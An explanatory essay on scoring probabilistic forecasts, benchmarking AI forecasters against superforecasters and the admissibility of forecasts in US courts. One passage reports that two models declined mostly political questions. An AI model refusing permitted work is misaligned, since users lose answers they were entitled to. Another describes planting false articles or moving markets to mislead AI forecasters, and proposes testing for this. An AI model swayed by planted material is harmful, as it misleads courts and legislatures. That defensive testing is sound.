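The skill score expresses this as a proportion. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. For the bail tool it is 1 − 0.18/0.21, or about 14%. A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the reference, and a negative score means it did worse.

Published skill scores are often about this size. *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data*, a study of Nigeria, reports a Brier score of 0.185 for its best model and 0.215 for the base rate, again an improvement of 14%. An ordinary regression on the same data scored 0.195, an improvement of 9%, so most of the gain was available without machine learning. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no search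 and no context. On roughly 1,500 questions that were settled after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 and the base rate scored 0.216, a skill of 11% to 15%. The smallest model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.234, so users would have done better with the base rate. All six models are now old, and current forecasters can search the news.

A raw Brier score can mean very little without a reference score. Suppose a vendor reports a score of 0.02 for forecasts of whether defendants will be arrested for violence during release, in a place where the base rate is 2%. A tool that gave every defendant a 0% chance would also score exactly 0.02, and one that gave everyone 2% would score slightly better, at 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. On questions with a base rate of 50%, the same 0.02 would be a skill of 92%. The bail tool's 0.18 reflects real knowledge about the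 defendants, even though it is nine times the vendor's score and lower scores are better.

The choice of reference can inflate skill too. Suppose a test pools equal numbers of defendants from two counties, with base rates of 10% and 50%. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 30% for everyone scores 0.21. A tool that gives each defendant their own county's base rate scores 0.17, for a skill of 19%, although it can't distinguish between any two defendants from the same county. The reference should therefore be the base rate that the judge or agency already knows for the place where they will use the forecast.

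### How many forecasts a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its forecasts beat a reference by 0.01 on the Brier score, which is a typical gap between good forecasters. For each question, subtract one score from the other. The average of these differences estimates the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. For that, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). With a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives

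2.8 × 0.1/√*n* = 0.01, so √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784.

The claim needs roughly 780 resolved questions. The standard deviation depends mostly on how far apart the two forecasters' probabilities are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that it equals twice that difference multiplied by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the true probability. When the true probability is 50%, it is 0.1 for forecasters who differ by 10 percentage points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a difference of 15 points and use a one-sided test of whether the forecaster is better. They get 1,392 questions for a score gap of 0.01, 348 for 0.02 and 56 for 0.05.

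Halving the gap between two forecasters' scores quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it, so many published comparisons are too small to show which forecaster is better. In the study by Li and colleagues, two versions of Claude Sonnet differed by 0.004. With a standard deviation of 0.1, confirming that gap would take about 4,900 questions, and the study had fewer than 1,500. Sample size also affects what "equal" means. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its ForecastBench test, it meant that the two were statistically indistinguishable.

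Forecasters still publicize comparisons based on small samples. The day after the US elections of November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported Brier scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Alaska was still too close to call, and the figures assumed a Democratic win there. A Republican win would have raised the company's score to 0.108, a bigger change than the gap between the two scores. About two-fifths of that gap came from Iowa, where Good Judgment's forecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

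These were also not really 16 separate tests. In Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, Good Judgment's forecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. The party doing well overall that night could explain all four results. The figure of 780 holds only if the questions are independent, and a vendor that updates its forecast of the same election every day for a year still has only one result.

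Risk tools can meet this standard fairly easily, since a large court system handles thousands of defendants a year. Forecasts of rare events are harder to check because small probabilities require many cases. If the true risk is twice the stated one, an analyst needs about 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error when the stated probability is 1%, and about 10,000 when it is 0.1%. A state could eventually find 10,000 comparable defendants, but nobody will find that many comparable banking crises.

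A forecast of what a one-off policy will do can be checked against at most one case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. The score has to come from other questions, and the policy's proponent has to argue that the policy resembles them. That argument requires a judgement about economics or crime, which no scoring rule can supply.

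### Unequal costs of errors

Critics of the Brier score object that it ignores who gets hurt when a forecast is wrong. A judge may think it much worse to release a dangerous person than to detain a harmless one, or the reverse, but the formula doesn't account for either view.

The Brier score reflects a judgment about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, because it averages over all possible ratios between them. Suppose courts flag an event when its forecast probability reaches their threshold *t*, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each court counts a false positive as a harm of *t* and a false negative as a harm of 1 − *t*, which is the ratio that makes *t* the right threshold. If the event happens after a forecast of *p*, the courts with thresholds above *p* failed to flag it, and the average harm across all courts is (1 − *p*)²/2. If it doesn't happen,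 the courts with thresholds at or below *p* flagged it wrongly, and the average harm is *p*²/2. The Brier score is double the average harm in each case.

No court uses every threshold, so the objection is right about any particular decision. Suppose a second hypothetical tool assesses the same 1,000 defendants. It gives 100% to 110 people who are certain to miss a hearing and 21% to the other 890, of whom 190 also miss one. Its Brier score is 0.149, which is better than the first tool's 0.18. But at Philadelphia's threshold of 28%, it flags only the 110 and produces 190 false negatives. If each false negative counts as 2.6 false positives, the harm is 190 × 2.6, or 494. The first tool flags 400 people, with 190 false positives and 90 false negatives, for a harm of 190 + 90 × 2.6, or 424. A court with Philadelphia's priorities should therefore prefer the first tool, despite its worse Brier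 score.

Proponents can address this by reporting both the Brier score and the cost-weighted harm at the threshold the court will use. The harm figure can't replace the Brier score, because changing a forecast doesn't affect it unless the forecast crosses the threshold. The first tool could give all 400 flagged people 100% instead of 60%, and its harm would still be 424.

When officials haven't settled on a ratio, or judges use different ones, a decision curve is more useful. It plots the benefit of using the tool at each threshold in a plausible range, next to the benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody. The benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus *t*/(1 − *t*) times the share that are false positives. At a threshold of 28%, it is about 0.14 for the first tool, 0.11 for the second and 0.03 for flagging everyone. If the second tool overtakes the first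 at some higher threshold, their curves will cross there, and officials can argue about whether their own threshold is above or below that point.

### Confident mistakes about rare events

The Brier score also barely penalizes a forecaster for giving a rare event far too low a probability. Suppose the true chance of a violent arrest is 2% and a tool estimates it at 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 200. By the formula above, the error adds (0.0199)², or about 0.0004, to an expected score of 0.0196. This makes the score 2% worse, a difference that would go unnoticed in most tests. The expected log score rises from 0.098 to 0.184, which is 88% worse.

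For rare and serious outcomes, the log score clearly gives better warning of bad forecasts, but its severity can be a problem. Decker's second market was right in 99% of matches but would have an infinitely bad log score, because it gave zero probability to outcomes that then happened. One clerical error in the outcome data could give a good tool the same score. Analysts often avoid this by limiting forecasts to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, but the limits they choose can then determine the ranking.

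The two scores can also rank ordinary tools differently. *CRC-TrustBench*, a benchmark for detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria, compared three models on data from countries they had not been trained on. Before recalibration, model M1 had the best Brier score (0.180, against 0.190 for M2), but M2 had the best log score (0.609, against 0.630 for M1). M1 probably made more of its mistakes with high confidence. After the researchers recalibrated the probabilities, M1 was best on both scores. A vendor who reports only one proper score may have picked it after seeing both, so courts and agencies should ask for both.

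### Errors that cancel out

Calibration on average can hide serious miscalibration in a part of the cases. A tool that gives everyone 20% in two neighbourhoods, where the true rates are 10% and 30%, is perfectly calibrated over the two combined and wrong for every resident of both. (The same problem arises with racial groups, where it has caused the most argument.)

The largest study of calibration so far found errors of this kind, although overall, events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published the study in the journal PNAS in October 2026. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, four sites where many people bet on or estimate future events. The forecasts spanned twelve subject areas and ten years, and were made hours to years ahead.

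But the average hid consistent errors in particular areas. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a report on the study, the sites overstated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and understated the chances of events connected with elections. Governments are especially likely to want forecasts on these subjects. An official who read only the average result could act on a 30% chance of war without knowing that the sites' forecasts of military conflict have tended to be too high.

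Decker objects to the study on different grounds, since a forecaster who always gives the base rate would pass its main test. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, is open to this criticism because it treats early calibration, when information is scarce, as a sign that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". A forecaster with no information about individual events can be calibrated however far off the events are by staying near the base rate. NEWSru.co.il reports that the sites were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that later gains in accuracy came mainly from distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In Murphy's terms, reliability was good from early on, and the later improvement was mostly in resolution.

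Decker compared Brier scores and found that the prediction markets consistently beat every alternative forecast except those of sports bookmakers. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, an Uppsala University system that forecasts deaths in combat. So a forecaster can be biased about wars and still be the best available.

Correcting the known bias, by lowering forecasts of conflict and raising those about elections, works only if the bias stays the same. Recalibration in *CRC-TrustBench* improved the average scores of all three models, but it made some models worse in some countries because the correction for each country was estimated without that country's data.

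It is safer to check calibration directly in the group or subject area where a court or agency will use the forecast. Each group needs enough cases, and even a set of a million forecasts shrinks quickly once an analyst separates elections from wars and one-week forecasts from one-year forecasts. The number of possible groups is also unlimited. If an analyst tests 100 well-calibrated groups at the usual 5% level, about five will look miscalibrated by chance, and critics and vendors can each report only the results that support their case. The court or agency should therefore name the groups that matter to its decision before anyone runs the test.

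## The track record of AI forecasters

Good scores are evidence of skill only if the forecasts came before the outcomes and the forecaster reported every forecast. Developers of AI forecasters often offer weaker evidence. One startup founder told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. In a market with fair prices, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. That makes luck unlikely for any particular trader, but if 57,000 people each gambled $35, one of them could easily end up with $2 million, and nobody would hear about the others.

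For a track record to count, someone other than the forecaster should set the questions and the rules for settling them before anyone makes a forecast. Each forecast needs a timestamp from before the outcome was known. The record should include every question and every version of the system, even the ones that did badly. It should also compare the system's forecasts with those from a simple baseline and from skilled people on the same questions.

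A forecasting record can be incomplete without any intent to mislead. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. A legislature would probably want forecasts on the same subjects.

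### Tests on past events

In a live test, the model forecasts events that haven't happened yet, so it can't have seen the outcomes, but the results take weeks or months. Developers often prefer a backtest, in which the model forecasts as if it were a past date and they can score its answers immediately. The risk is leakage, where information from after that date reaches the model, which can happen in several ways.

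A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, the paper *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome. The usual remedy is to ask only about events that happen after the model's training data ends.

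Searching the web can also reveal the outcome. An old web address may show updated text, and an old article may have today's headlines in the sidebar. Search rankings can leak information too, because pages that became important after an event rise to the top.

The choice of questions is a less obvious source of leakage. If a backtest run in 2026 includes the question of whether a country will hold a referendum by 2030, the country has almost certainly held one already, because otherwise the question would still be open and researchers would have left it out.

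Wang and colleagues took care to keep later information from the models. They set their questions on July 1, 2026, and gave the models an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. For other web pages, they used a separate language model to check whether the text was public by then, without showing it the question or the answer. This check withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully, they found 14 that the first check had let through but that seemed to disclose later information.

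Even a few leaks can matter, because the differences between good forecasters are so small. In a backtest of the Bridgewater system described earlier, its developers reported a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate. The developers found leakage in only 1.65% of search results, but each forecast draws on many results, so the leaks could affect more than 3% of the questions. Finding the answers to 3% of the questions would explain the whole difference, because a system that finds an answer scores about 0 on that question instead of 0.11. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system from the market.

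Backtests are still a good way for developers to compare versions of a system quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on them as proof that any system forecasts as well as a superforecaster, and a court or agency should be at least as careful.

### ForecastBench

The main live comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated data, such as whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent than their average over the past year. The rest are "market questions" from prediction sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. New systems join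 the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier results are too unstable.

The systems answer different questions at different times, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price. It then converts the adjusted score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. In October 2026, Harford reported index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters (a Brier score of about 0.097), 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

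In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the statistical parity mentioned earlier. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first identified AI system to score higher than the superforecasters on market questions.

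The institute cautioned that the results could change as more questions are settled. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it said the statistical adjustment that makes the comparison possible "grows less reliable over time".

Failing to detect a difference between two forecasters doesn't prove that they are equal, since a test with too few questions can miss even a large difference. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered the human round on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. Its confidence intervals imply that the market half of the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.035 in Brier score, which is larger than the 0.030 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released nearly two years apart. The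 other half, with 521 settled dataset questions, is probably more precise.

To show that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, the tester should first decide how large a gap between them would matter. If the limit is 0.01, the whole confidence interval for the gap has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. A p-value above 0.05, even one as high as 0.41, doesn't show that the forecasters are equally good.

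### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's announcement. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but several of its criticisms are right.

One objection to comparing the AI systems with superforecasters is that the systems keep improving, while the human benchmark dates from 2024. The benchmark also probably understates what superforecasters can do, because they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. However, the benchmark is the median of their forecasts, so it already has some of the advantage of a group over an individual.

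Good Judgment also thinks many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too easy to answer from data. The company says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and other problems with little data.

The number of systems entered, now in the hundreds, is another concern. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

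The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On the main leaderboard, systems can see a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying is a sensible strategy because markets are accurate, but it reveals little about the model's own ability.

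Dominus measured how much the entrants improved on the market price. A forecaster that repeated the price would score about 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The basic models that the institute runs itself scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still lower than the score for copying it exactly.

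Of the 527 entrants with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price they had seen. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close to that threshold.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system don't need the correction, because other people had already singled them out in July. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for a high score on many of the same questions.

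The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so the copying objection applies to them as well. There is also some evidence that AI agents can match a market without seeing its prices. When Wang and colleagues blocked known prediction-market sites, the leading agents still did about as well as Polymarket on 54 of its questions. The sample is small, and news articles may have quoted the odds, but the result is hard to explain by copying alone.

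An AI forecaster that depends on betting market prices would usually have none to copy when forecasting for a court or legislature, because few markets cover questions such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing or what a bill will do.

Public bodies often have their own forecasts, and an AI forecaster can improve them even if it is less accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four small or older models on 4,974 past questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still improved the score by 3.4%, because the models' errors differed from those of the existing forecasts. The improvement was only about half as large when the models saw the existing forecast first, so an agency that wants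 a second opinion should not show the AI its own estimate. Because the test used past questions, some information about the outcomes may have leaked to the models.

Dominus also found that the index's scale moves as new questions enter the pool. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Two expert witnesses could quote correct scores for the same people that differ by nearly five points, so a court should ask for the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same date.

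The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. No results seem to have come out by early December.

### Metaculus

Metaculus tournaments avoid several of these problems. The site pays professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, to answer some of the same questions as AI bots during the same season. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see those forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so it doesn't choose bots that were merely lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

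The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson reports the average scores in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
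| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is the one implied by the published p-value of 0.935.)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%, with an interval from 5% less to 2% more. That interval is much better evidence of near-equality than a high p-value, because it limits how large the gap can be. The summer score is closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because its interval is wider.

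In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where professionals still led bots "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September, showed that this was no longer true. But some individual professionals are still ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer tournament, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals, so a vendor has to show the record of the system it is selling, not a result for "AI forecasters" in general.

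Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete on one leaderboard. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In late August, with the summer cup still running, AI systems held five of its top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head competitions. The spring cup had only about fifty questions, and entrants choose how many to answer.

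The choice of comparison group can make the same result look very different. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

The results show that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. They closed most of the gap in about a year. Alexander expects general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude to catch up with the specialised systems by the end of 2026.

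Even the best forecasters leave a lot of uncertainty. Harford points out that someone who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't would have the same index score as the superforecasters. On the questions that Wang and colleagues used, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that from always answering 50%.

### From tournaments to courts and legislatures

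Tournament questions mostly concern the next few weeks or months. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, 33 still had no counted outcome more than two years later, so the results are least informative about the longest forecasts. Laws often have their main effects after five or ten years, and no language-model forecaster has existed long enough to have a live record of forecasts that far ahead.

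Tournaments also select questions that have clear answers. Metaculus removed 30 of its 327 spring questions for reasons such as an ambiguous outcome. A family court deciding whether a child will be safe with a parent has to rule even if nobody agrees on how to measure safety. It could ask for the probability of something measurable instead, such as another report to child protection services, but that would be a forecast of reports rather than of safety.

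Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Alexander describes AI as an anomaly, because top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. One miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction should worry a legislature that wants to regulate AI. About a year earlier, the institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, the kind legislatures need most.

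The system a public body uses may also differ from the one that produced the track record. Cassi changed how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026, and Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a tournament. Updates usually improve a system, but they can introduce new errors. Keeping the old version avoids those errors, but its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Search reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

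The most important difference between tournaments and court cases may be that court cases have opponents. A company that expects an AI forecast to affect a lawsuit or regulation could publish misleading articles for the system to find. Wang and colleagues found that, even in an ordinary test, agents sometimes relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements. They also found that models gained more from searching when they read more pages, but reading more also exposes them to more planted material. A forecaster that relies on market prices is also vulnerable, because a party with enough money could move the price in a market with few traders. Ordinary tournament results don't show how well a system would resist either tactic.

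### A record that a public body could demand

A budget office or court administration could run its own live test before it relies on an AI forecaster. It should write the questions itself, or hire someone independent of the vendor to write them, and draw them from the subjects and time ranges in which it will use the system. Each question needs a closing date and a named source for the answer. Detecting a gap of 0.01 in Brier score would take about 800 questions under the assumptions given earlier. At $8 per question, the price of Astral Codex Ten's forecast, the test would cost $6,400.

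The vendor should submit each forecast to a dated log that it can't edit, along with the system's version and the pages the system read. If the system declines to answer a question, the log should record a default forecast, such as the 50% that ForecastBench enters, so that the vendor gains nothing by skipping hard questions.

The vendor's system should be compared with a simple baseline, the body's existing method and skilled people on the same questions. Human forecasts are expensive, but people needn't answer every question; Metaculus gave its professionals a random third of the spring questions. The vendor's system should not have access to any of these other forecasts until it has submitted its own. For each comparison, the report should give the average difference in score and its confidence interval, and the body should state in advance how large a shortfall it would accept.

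Part of the test should be a deliberate attempt to mislead the AI. In a closed copy of the web, an independent team could add false or outdated articles to the search results for some questions and measure how much the forecasts change.

When the vendor changes the model, the old and new versions should both answer the same new questions until there are enough results to compare them. The log should also report scores separately by how far ahead each forecast looks, so that a legislator reading a forecast for 2040 can see how many of the system's forecasts that far ahead have been settled.

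## When courts admit scientific and machine evidence

US judges have decided for a century which experts a jury may hear, and some of those experts make forecasts. Economists estimate what an injured worker would have earned by retirement and, in merger trials, predict whether prices will rise. In some states, the government can keep confining a person who has finished a sentence for a sex offence if a jury accepts a psychologist's forecast that he is likely to commit another.

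The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert (admissibility), and the jury then decides how far to believe that expert (weight). The judge should exclude a forecast from a bad method, because jurors who hear "80%" cannot easily tell whether anyone checked the method's earlier forecasts.

### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear from a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court refused to allow the testimony because the technique was not "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field". Most American courts eventually adopted this test, and several large states, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use a version of it.

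The Frye test is convenient for judges, who can ask what specialists think instead of assessing the science. But it keeps out good new methods, and it can let in bad ones because the "field" may consist mostly of people who make their living from the technique.

The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of people had found no link, so the families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is reliable and bears on the facts in dispute. It suggested five factors, though judges don't have to use them all: whether the technique can be and has been tested,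 whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with experts whose data were sound but didn't support their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different cancer. The Court agreed with the trial judge that there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on whether to admit expert testimony. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same forecasting system, and an appeals court may uphold both.

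In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the reliability requirement from scientists to every kind of expert. An engineer had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect. The Court asked whether the engineer's method could reliably explain the failure of this particular tyre, which was badly worn and had two poorly repaired punctures. It didn't doubt that experts can learn a lot from inspecting tyres in general. *Kumho Tire* is probably the most useful of these cases for forecasts, because it means a vendor can't rely on its system being good at forecasting in general.

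### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains most of this doctrine. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, (b) the expert had enough facts or data to work from, (c) the testimony comes from reliable methods, and (d) the opinion follows from applying those methods reliably to the case.

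Federal Rule of Evidence 702 did not include the words "more likely than not" until December 2023, although the Supreme Court had set that standard for admissibility decades earlier. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight. A judge who thought an expert's data were thin would admit the testimony anyway and leave the problem to cross-examination. The 2023 amendment also reworded Rule 702(d) to apply to the opinion itself, so that an expert with a sound method can't claim more than the method supports.

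The admissibility standard applies to the forecasting method, so a court can admit a forecast that gives an event a 7% chance and exclude one that gives it 95%. Suppose a psychologist uses a risk tool on a 60-year-old man. The judge decides under Rule 702(c) and (d) whether the tool works for men of that age. If it does, and the lawyers disagree about whether one old arrest should raise his risk from 32% to 35%, their disagreement affects how much weight the forecast gets, not whether it is admitted.

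### The *Daubert* factors applied to a forecast

Anyone can test a forecasting method by waiting for the outcomes. The judge should ask whether the system made its test forecasts before the outcomes were known, whether the version tested is the one used in the case, and whether the test questions resembled the one in dispute.

Journals often take longer to peer-review a paper than AI companies take to replace the model it describes. Publication is also weak protection against the errors that matter most here. For example, most of the papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review used data unsuitable for forecasting.

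A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in New York, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge used three computers to ask Copilot the same question about an investment's past growth and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to just over $951,000.

Those differences were small, and the correct figure already existed. Forecasts leave more room for abuse. If a system's answers to one question vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, a lawyer who runs it 20 times and keeps the highest answer will get about 65% on average. That turns an even chance into "more likely than not". The party offering the forecast should therefore have to set the wording of the question and the number of runs in advance, and disclose every run.

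**Error rate.** The Court's example in *Daubert* was a technique for identifying speakers from voice recordings. An identification is either right or wrong when the expert makes it. A forecasting tool has several error rates, which can differ widely. The table gives five for the hypothetical tool discussed earlier, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.

| Possible "error rate" | 2% base rate | 30% base rate |
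| --- | --- | --- |
| All predictions that were wrong | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Non-offenders whom the tool flagged | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Offenders whom the tool missed | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Flagged people who did not offend | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Unflagged people who did offend | 0.8% | 13.8% |

At the 2% base rate, one expert could truthfully testify that the tool has an error rate of 20%, and the opposing expert that it is wrong about 93% of the people it flags. The second figure is the relevant one for a defendant the tool has flagged. It has to be calculated for a population like the defendant's and at the threshold that produced the flag, because a different threshold would change every number in the table.

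A low error rate can also be a poor test of reliability. Suppose each of 1,000 defendants has a 40% chance of missing a hearing, and a perfect forecaster gives each of them 40%. If the court counts any forecast below 50% as a "no", the forecaster will be wrong about roughly 400 of them, or 40%. Where the base rate of violence is 2%, a tool that never flags anyone for violence has an error rate of only 2%. A judge who applied the error-rate factor literally would exclude the perfect forecaster and admit the useless tool. Calibration and skill relative to the base rate are better evidence of reliability.

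Whether AI forecasts are generally accepted depends on the field and the task. People who study forecasting broadly accept that the best AI systems are good at short-term questions with clear answers. That acceptance doesn't extend to a ten-year forecast of a company's profits, so a court that still uses the Frye test, which requires general acceptance, should probably exclude one.

*Joiner* applies when a lawyer uses a system's past record to support its forecast in a particular case. A system may have an excellent record of forecasting elections and economic data up to three months ahead. If a lawyer uses that record to support a forecast of when a patient will be able to work again, the gap is much like the one in *Joiner* between the mouse studies and the electrician's cancer. To close it, the lawyer would need results from the system's forecasts for similar patients.

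### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jury had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had not examined Barefoot testified for the prosecution, answering hypothetical questions based on the evidence. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance that Barefoot would be violent again at "one hundred percent and absolute".

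The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two-thirds of the time. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court nevertheless held that the Constitution allowed such testimony against Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984. The Court remarked that nobody had suggested that psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time". It reasoned that defence lawyers could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call their own, and that the jury could decide whom to believe.

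The Court had a point that predictions can be useful even if they are wrong two times out of three, as Finley's tornado warnings showed. Suppose 33% of the prisoners predicted to be violent go on to commit serious violence. If the rate among all comparable prisoners (the base rate) is 10%, the psychiatrists have identified an unusually dangerous group, but if it is also 33%, their predictions have added nothing. We can't tell which is true from the association's figure without knowing the base rate.

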